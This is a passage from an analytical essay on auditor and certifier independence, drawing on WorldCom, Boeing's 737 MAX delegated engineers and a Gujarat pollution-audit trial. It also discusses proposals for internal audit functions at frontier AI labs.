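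On 17 June Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking about prepaid capacity. An accountant who had made one of the entries said she did not know what it was for. The head of her department said he had no idea what the term meant. Myers then admitted that he had no documents to support the entries and was not going to create any. He said he had been uncomfortable with the entries, but they were difficult to stop once they had started.

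On 20 June, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to give him the rest of the week to find other costs that WorldCom could have treated as investments. Bobbitt refused, and the audit committee met that day. Sullivan argued that the line costs would bring in revenue later. Some directors without accounting training found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the company. Sullivan also said the transfers might have begun a quarter earlier than the auditors had found. That quarter turned out to include another $771 million in transfers.

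KPMG and Andersen told the committee on 24 June that the transfers broke accounting rules, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. The next day the board dismissed Sullivan, accepted Myers's resignation and told the public that WorldCom had wrongly moved $3.852 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. It later found another $3.831 billion of misreported earnings and wrote off about $80 billion of the assets on its books.

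### Why Cooper succeeded when she did

Cooper still reported to Sullivan while she pursued the audit, but the people around him had changed. The board had forced Ebbers out in April. KPMG had only just become the company's outside auditor, so Malone had no earlier opinion on the accounts to defend. The SEC had sent the company a letter of inquiry in March. The collapse of the energy company Enron had also made directors generally nervous about accounting.

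Bobbitt's conduct suggests how much Ebbers's departure mattered. At an earlier board meeting, he had backed a statement by Ebbers to avoid embarrassing him, though he later called the statement a lie. After Ebbers left, Bobbitt refused to give Sullivan even a few days.

This fits the comparison between p × B and q × L for an auditor deciding whether to speak. Because the chairman had already taken Cooper's side, someone was more likely to act, and Sullivan was less likely to get the committee to agree to dismiss her. Her persistence also mattered, since other people with the same facts had kept quiet for more than a year. But the audit would probably not have gone as well in July 2001, when Myers could shut her team out of the accounts with one instruction.

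The details of those weeks are less certain than the sums and the missing documents, which do not depend on anyone's memory. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, so their account relies heavily on Cooper, Bobbitt and Malone, all of whom it portrays favorably.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley and the New York exchange changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom's announcement. Two sections of the act address the reasons WorldCom's staff had given for keeping quiet.

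Section 301 makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and requires every committee member to be independent of management. The committee must also set up a way to receive complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous ones from employees. WorldCom had told its staff to take concerns to their manager, to human resources or to a legal department hundreds of miles away in Washington. Many employees told the investigators they had seen no independent outlet.

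Section 806 forbids public companies to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports to the government, to a supervisor, or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate, so it would very probably have covered Cooper's call to Bobbitt. Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department takes too long. If they win, they can get their jobs back, with back pay.

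Section 301 affects p and q in the auditor's calculation, and section 806 mainly reduces L. Neither section bars an executive from setting an internal auditor's pay or budget. Section 806 covers reports of fraud and violations of securities rules, so it may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous product unless the company has misled its investors.

The New York Stock Exchange added a requirement in 2003 that every listed company have an internal audit function. A company may hire an outside firm to do the work, but not the firm that audits its accounts. The rule would have changed nothing at WorldCom, which already had internal auditors and whose shares traded on Nasdaq, an exchange without such a rule. It also does not specify who may dismiss the head of internal audit.

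### Pressure on auditors who can go to the board

Thirteen years after WorldCom, Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Patricia Miller, a former chairman of the IIA, surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America about attempts to interfere with their work. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) reports that 55% had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% had been told at least once not to audit a high-risk area. Another instruction, which 32% had received, was to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

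The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) mentions physical threats, threats of dismissal, and cuts in staff and budgets. Miller, who also drew on 23 interviews and a focus group, lists what happened to audit chiefs who resisted. Some lost their jobs in a "restructuring" or negotiated a payment to leave. Others stayed, but executives restricted their access to information or stopped talking to them. One audit chief reported an issue to the board over an executive's objections and was then shut out of key executive meetings.

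That last case shows that a reporting line to the board is not enough on its own. The board may well have listened, but it could not make executives cooperate with an auditor who had gone over their heads. An auditor who no longer hears what executives are planning will find less the following year. Miller lists weak audit committees among the things that worsen the pressure.

The percentages include anyone who had received such an instruction even once, and do not show how many obeyed. Some of the disputes were probably honest disagreements about wording, since the interviews included cases that a conversation had settled. People with a bad experience may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The figures cover audit chiefs with all kinds of reporting lines, so we cannot use them to measure how much reporting directly to the board helps.

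A much larger survey the same year found a lower rate. According to The IIA, it had 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, and only 26% of them were heads of audit. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that 23% of the internal auditors surveyed said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. The gap between 23% and 55% is not surprising, because executives who want a finding changed will usually speak to the head of audit rather than her junior staff.

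An experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors comes closer to testing the reporting line itself. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) varied the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee, then compared how high the auditors rated the risk. They also surveyed auditors about the personal threats they perceived.

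Auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported high risk to the audit committee than when they reported it to management, so they lowered their ratings. Regulators and the profession would have expected franker ratings from those who reported to the committee. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence.

A likely explanation is that a high rating does more damage when it goes to the board. A manager can fix the problem quietly, but directors may ask why management let it arise, and the auditor still has to work with those managers. She may also fear having to defend an alarming judgment to directors who barely know her.

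The experiment was artificial, since nobody could really lose a job, and it does not show which group's ratings were closer to the truth. Still, understating a high risk of fraud is a more expensive mistake than overstating it. The result also suggests that the invented example of the AI lab auditor was too optimistic. Even with a board that reads her report and is the only body that can dismiss her, she would go back to keeping quiet if she put her chance of losing her job above about 22% ($175,000 ÷ $800,000). Her beliefs about the directors matter as much as her contract. At WorldCom, Cooper had a fairly good idea of what Bobbitt would do because he had already backed her once.

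### The case for internal audit at AI labs

Schuett argues that frontier AI developers should have internal auditors too. The people who build a model often test it during training as well. They have strong reasons to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Labs have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards fall behind their models' abilities. A pause would be very expensive, and the staff who would have to call for one are under pressure to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could sit in on the discussions, interview staff and check whether the lab is following its safety policy.

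Schuett cites OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as a warning to boards that depend on executives for information, though he says it is hard to tell what an internal audit team would have changed. Such a team might at least have spared the directors from relying on a memo that its author had barely checked.

He also proposes letting staff take safety concerns to the auditors, who could pass them to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. WorldCom had internal auditors, but nobody seems to have brought them a concern about the accounts until April 2002. Staff at a lab would need to believe that the auditors did not report to the executives the complaints were about.

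Schuett raises three objections to his own proposal. First, auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks the delay would benefit society and possibly the company, but executives racing a competitor may disagree. Second, senior managers can undermine the auditors' independence through informal influence, so he wants outside auditors as well. Third, the results depend heavily on individual skill, and few people know both auditing and AI, so he thinks labs should train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

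He concludes that these problems do not outweigh the benefits. He cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

The harder problem is probably the lack of agreed standards. Some directors found Sullivan persuasive, but his defence failed because two accounting firms could say that he had broken established rules. Schuett acknowledges that audit methods for frontier AI do not yet exist. An executive who overruled a worried safety team could therefore present the dispute as a reasonable difference of opinion much more easily than Sullivan could. Auditors' findings would be harder to dispute if they checked whether a lab had carried out the tests it had promised, which is a question of fact.

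### Staffing, access and timing

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as security and monitoring) and of how the company makes decisions. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, may delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and last longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet it failed to fix a weakness it already knew about.

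A lab could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors would know the company well and keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may feel that the lab is checking its own work. An outside firm would look more independent and could start sooner, but the lab would have to share more sensitive material with it. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. They also say that auditors' pay should not depend on building or releasing models. This would be difficult at a company that pays its staff largely in shares, because a delayed release could reduce the value of the auditors' holdings.

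Gomez and colleagues list the evidence auditors may need, from least to most sensitive. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show how a safeguard should work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow the procedures, and logs, test results or the model itself to check the technical controls. A lab can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors see the most sensitive material only for a limited time, in a secure and monitored environment. If the lab still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

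The WorldCom case is a good argument for that last rule. Managers repeatedly refused to give Andersen access to the computerised ledger, and the investigators found no sign that Andersen told the audit committee about the refusals. Morse found the false entries in that ledger soon after he gained access to it.

Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a lab could release three between audits. They suggest annual audits for decision-making and the more stable systems, and audits every three or six months for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident. Auditors could also do quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and use software to check some controls continuously. More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time, which limits how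 often a lab can run them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives labs some reason to act. Commitment 8 requires companies that sign to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But each company decides who does the assessing, so a lab can comply without creating an internal audit team.

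Schuett, relying on public information, found that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function as of 2024. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues named no lab with one, and they saw little evidence that anyone was checking the labs' governance and company-wide controls, as opposed to particular models. Whether any lab has set up such a team in 2026 is unconfirmed. Google and Meta have corporate internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but those auditors may not examine the safety testing of AI models. A lab that listed its shares in New York would have to create an internal audit function within a year, but under the exchange's rule the lab could decide whether the auditors examined its models.

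## Boeing: engineers paid by the company to certify its aircraft for the regulator

AI labs have few agreed standards for an auditor to apply, but aircraft makers have had them for decades. American manufacturers also need approval from a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for every new design before an airline can fly it, but their own engineers do most of the approval work on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, some of these engineers asked about faults in the 737 MAX that later contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths, but their questions apparently never reached the FAA.

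### Who chose the engineers and who paid them

Congress allows the FAA to delegate certification to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, employed by a manufacturer or working as independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, under which it authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to test and approve designs for the regulator.

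The fullest account of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its main findings are based on Boeing's own emails and documents, and other investigators reached similar conclusions about the FAA's oversight.

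Boeing had about 1,500 delegated engineers, then known as authorised representatives. Their job was to decide as the FAA would, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and chose them with little involvement from the FAA. They also lost their regular contact with the regulator. Boeing managers and advisers passed on their questions instead, partly because the FAA's experts had been receiving too many. An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that he and his colleagues used to know they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check was "no longer there".

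The FAA can withdraw an engineer's authority, but it rarely does, and in one case it took more than three years. The agency also had reason to doubt the people in charge of Boeing's unit. In a 2015 settlement that covered many other problems, it made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in the unit "will not advocate" for the company.

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. They had to check the work of the 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and also do certification work of their own.

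### What Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019.

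Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The House committee found several points at which delegated engineers knew something important about MCAS or its sensors:

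- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four delegated engineers knew about the test, which Boeing mentioned in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.
- In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to tell people outside the company that it was an addition to an existing system, and a delegated engineer agreed.
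- In 2015 a delegated engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA means angle of attack). Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor.
- In June 2016 MCAS repeatedly worked against a pilot during a test flight. A delegated engineer raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but his colleagues largely dismissed them. On the repeated activation, Boeing found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
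- In August 2017 Boeing realised that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. A delegated engineer agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety, but it was part of the design that the FAA had approved, so every aircraft should have had a working one.

The committee found no evidence that any of these engineers told the FAA. Boeing disputed one part of this account. Its lawyer wrote that those at the 2013 meeting had only agreed to keep the name MCAS, but he left out the part of the record about describing the system differently to outsiders.

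### Where the information stopped

Fear does not explain the engineers' silence in every case. The engineer who worried about the sensor in 2016 raised his concern with colleagues, who were working to finish the aircraft. FAA rules did not require him to tell the regulator as well, and the committee accepts that not every case broke the agency's rules or guidance. Raising the problem internally was less risky for him but also less likely to lead to action. Nobody has shown whether he considered going to the FAA or was afraid to.

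The information did not reach the MAX programme's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, either. In March 2016 he approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

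Delegation does not explain all of the FAA's failures. The agency's test pilots knew about the redesign from taking part in the flight tests, but they did not tell other FAA offices. Within hours of the redesign's approval, an FAA group that dealt with pilot training let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Neither that group nor the office that oversaw Boeing learned about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the agency had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

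An engineer who did go to the FAA might also have found managers there reluctant to act. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff responded to a survey, but 34% of those who did said fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report problems.

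Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the MAX factory, not a delegated engineer, but his case suggests that removing the threat of dismissal is not enough. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing kept increasing its output. Pierson retired early that August, so Boeing could no longer dismiss him when he wrote to every member of its board in February 2019. None of the directors replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. There is no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash, but the directors could not have known that when they received his letter.

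### Surveys of pressure and fear

In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers about "undue pressure". Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% had perceived such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four in five of those who had perceived pressure had done so more than once. In their comments, engineers mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to Boeing and to the FAA.

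A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. When its members asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. This barely addressed their question, because an engineer can know how to report a problem and still expect to suffer for reporting it.

Boeing repeated the survey in 2019. The FAA questioned a sample of the engineers in 2021, and in 2022 Boeing paid an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to run another survey. The figures below for these later surveys come from Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* and AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*.

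| Survey | Who ran it | Responses | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences or retaliation for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 (60% of those asked) | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| May to July 2021 | FAA | A small sample | 35% (includes other obstacles to independence) | No figure |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab, for Boeing | About 710 (71% of those asked) | 14% | 24% |

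The two articles report different levels of pressure in 2019, and the surveys are not strictly comparable. Integrity Lab worked with the FAA on new questions for 2022. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* says the FAA's 2021 figure came from a small sample. HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* quotes one engineer who told the agency that Boeing's designers "don't listen and keep pushing".

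The fall between 2019 and 2022 is so large that some of it is probably real. Reports of interference fell by about two thirds, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third, and by 2022 more engineers feared retaliation than said they had experienced any interference. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who founded Integrity Lab, told The Seattle Times that those who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples. He attributed this to "lingering doubt" about whether Boeing had really changed.

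Soltes also said that about 20% of staff at any large multinational report a fear of retaliation, which would make 24% fairly ordinary. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called it "a terrible result". Dostert has the better argument, because Boeing's engineers were standing in for a safety regulator, unlike most employees of a multinational. The true figure may also have been higher. Aviation Week reported that Boeing appeared to be sorting the answers by location and job function, and engineers who feared being identified might have played down their concerns.

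### The 2020 law and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It forbids manufacturers to interfere with delegated engineers' work for the FAA and requires the agency to approve the people a manufacturer selects for that work. The act also requires the FAA to assign expert advisers to delegated engineers at companies that make large airliners or their engines. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's unit, told Aviation Week that every engineer in it now had at least one named contact at the FAA.

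This direct contact is probably the most useful change, because it lets engineers bypass the colleagues and managers who dismissed concerns about MCAS. FAA approval makes it harder for Boeing to fill the unit with people who will not cause trouble. It should also help with the agency's 2021 complaint that Boeing was appointing younger engineers without enough expertise.

The ban on interference looks weaker. It should deter a manager from threatening an engineer, but the colleagues who played down the sensor problem in 2016 would probably not have broken it, since they seem only to have disagreed with the engineer who raised it. The penalties have also been small. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on delegated engineers at its South Carolina factory, less than 1% of what simulator training for Southwest's pilots could have cost Boeing. The FAA's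 decision in 2022 to renew Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five may have worried the company more.

The inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing's process and structure still did not ensure that the engineers were adequately independent. Boeing has since moved the engineers who do the most certification work into separate groups, under supervisors with regulatory experience. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two are still open, according to the inspector general's website. One of these concerns the rules for adding new technology to old aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS.

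The 2020 act also ordered an independent study of safety at Boeing. The Air Current reported that 24 experts worked on it for a year. They published their findings in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. They found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and whom to lay off first. A direct line to the FAA does not change those decisions. Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps" but had "more work to do", according to Fortune (2024).

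The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for another three years in mid-2025. That September it let the company resume issuing some of the certificates that each finished MAX and 787 needs before delivery, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The agency had taken this work back after the MAX crashes and manufacturing problems with the 787.

It is harder to say whether the engineers feel safer. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) says that reports to Speak Up, its confidential reporting channel, rose by 220% in a year. Staff may have trusted the channel more, but they may also have had more to report or heard more about the channel. Speak Up is open to staff across the company, as was the survey described in Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), so neither can show whether fear has continued to fall among the engineers who act for the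 FAA.

### How much of the case for delegation survives

Supporters of delegation argue that the FAA lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to certify modern aircraft alone. Regulators in other countries also delegate such work. Supporters can also point to the safety record. Manufacturers have approved more than 90% of the certification work on many airliners for decades, and over the 20 years to 2018, US commercial aviation deaths per passenger fell by 95%. Only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018.

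This record is weak evidence for ODA. Before the programme existed, regulators had already certified many of the aircraft that flew in those years, and better pilot training and air traffic control also made flying safer. The figures exclude the two MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated both flights.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, and the MAX case partly supports it. Boeing's own engineers asked about the single sensor and the repeated activation more than two years before the first crash. An FAA office with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme might never have thought of those questions on its own. But the House committee believed that the FAA's specialists would probably have seen how MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known its details. The regulator needs company engineers to find problems, but somebody with no stake in the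 delivery schedule should judge how serious those problems are.

The shortage of staff is a good reason to delegate routine work, and the FAA designed ODA for that purpose. The agency was supposed to review new and safety-critical designs itself. MCAS was new, and the FAA at first kept responsibility for its safety documents but later delegated that too. Since the crashes, the FAA has shown that it can be stricter. Dostert pointed out that it had held up two new Boeing models and halted deliveries of the 787 for more than a year.

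Neither argument shows that Boeing had to choose the engineers or control their contact with the FAA. The 2020 act has changed both arrangements without ending delegation, but Boeing still pays the engineers. An outside body could employ them instead, as some already do for assessors at AI labs, though the engineers might then know less about the aircraft. We cannot tell from the MAX how much difference outside employment would make, because Boeing together controlled the engineers' appointment, pay, supervision and access to the regulator.

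## Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone other than the factory chooses and pays the private auditors who measure its pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors hired by the factories with auditors assigned to them at random and paid from a common fund. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

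### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds studies of development policy, helped pay for the experiment.) In response, the Gujarat High Court required yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the factory's waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the results to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

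Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The court added safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The prices suggest they were right. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. An auditor with a reputation for strictness would lose customers to a cheaper and more lenient one, so the factories had no need to threaten anyone.

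### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
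- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

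To score accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its readings vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged the two. An auditor who matched every back-check scored zero.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. These checks let the researchers compare auditors' readings with a second team's under both systems.

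### What the second team found

The pattern was clearest for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where factories hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the second team's back-checks. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the second team found that 59% did.

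The audit readings bunched just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. If factories had been cleaning up only as much as the law required, both would have bunched there. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did, probably because an auditor making up a reading had no reason to make it unusually low.

| | Factory hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
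| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to back-checks | About 56% | About 62% |

Across all pollutants, the gap between the auditors and the second team fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, a drop of 81%.

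Emissions change from day to day, so a single mismatch does not prove that an auditor lied, but these changes alone would raise readings as often as lower them. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, which may explain some of the gap under the old system. It is unlikely to explain the improvement, because factories under the new system also knew the dates and had more reason to prepare.

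Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund was paying. So the new system did not work just by attracting more honest firms. The comparison within firms is less certain when it also accounts for the back-checks, because far fewer readings are available.

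The researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

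The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution and many of them still exceeded the limit afterwards. These factories had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

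The new system also did nothing about factories that avoided the audit. About three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system, although the board could close them for it.

### Which change made the difference?

The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks, because every factory in the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each one alone, and they doubted that any would work well without the others. Auditors could pocket a higher fee, or hand part of it back to the factory, if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would have little effect while factories could still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the sampling.

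The effect of the accuracy payments can be partly separated from that of the other changes because the payments began a year later. Pollution reported under the new system had fallen through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group at the start of 2010, when the payments began. This suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more truthful than the other changes alone had.

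This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose who got the payments. That January, they also allocated auditors to factories again and showed the auditors their first-year accuracy scores to explain the formula. Seeing their own errors might have made auditors more careful even without a bonus.

Back-checks also change the comparison between p × B and q × L for an auditor deciding whether to speak, because they make silence risky. If d is the chance that a second team exposes her and F is what exposure would cost her, she reports when

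p × B + d × F > q × L

Speaking would leave the invented auditor who reported to an AI lab's finance chief $140,000 worse off than staying silent ($240,000 − $100,000). If there were a 20% chance of a back-check, and it always caught her silence, exposure would have to cost her more than $700,000 before she would speak. But if the finance chief could no longer dismiss her and q fell from 0.3 to 0.1, she would speak without any back-check. This illustrates why the researchers expected back-checks to be weak on their own.

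### What India adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. They needed the High Court's consent, so the first two took effect only in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a particular factory. Factories still pay, but at a set rate. ATIRA, a textile research association that audits factories, tells clients in its *environmental audit guide* that the board sets ATIRA's charges and considers auditors' quality and integrity when deciding how many clients each one gets.

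Gujarat did not keep the back-checks. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy", but 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were reading the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. None of the officials explained why. 3ie suggested that the reason might be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The state had cut the board's authorised posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, which audits the country's public bodies.

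Gujarat therefore kept the changes to who chooses the auditor and sets the fee, but dropped the back-checks that tested whether auditors were telling the truth. The trial's 81% may not hold for this smaller package. In 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General reported on audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019, and found that some of the air pollution figures did not match the board's own inspections or the factories' continuous monitors. The Comptroller did not say how large the differences were or in which direction, and many of the units, such as power stations and refineries, were unlike the small and medium-sized factories in the trial. The differences do not show that the reform failed, but back-checks are meant to catch them. The public could not look for them either, because the board did not publish the audit reports.

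Other states were slower to change. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) said in a circular that it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself, but 3ie found that Odisha had not changed its system by 2019. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. In March 2026, the government picked the National Productivity Council to run the system, and the council says on its website that application forms for auditors "will be available soon".

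Three of the four economists have since worked with the board on a trial of emissions trading in Surat. The trial relies on monitors that send live readings from factory chimneys. Factories in the trading scheme cut their emissions by 20% to 30%. The trial tested a market for pollution permits, so it does not confirm the result about auditors, but it shows another way to avoid the problem, which is to have monitors measure emissions instead of auditors.

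### How far the result applies to AI

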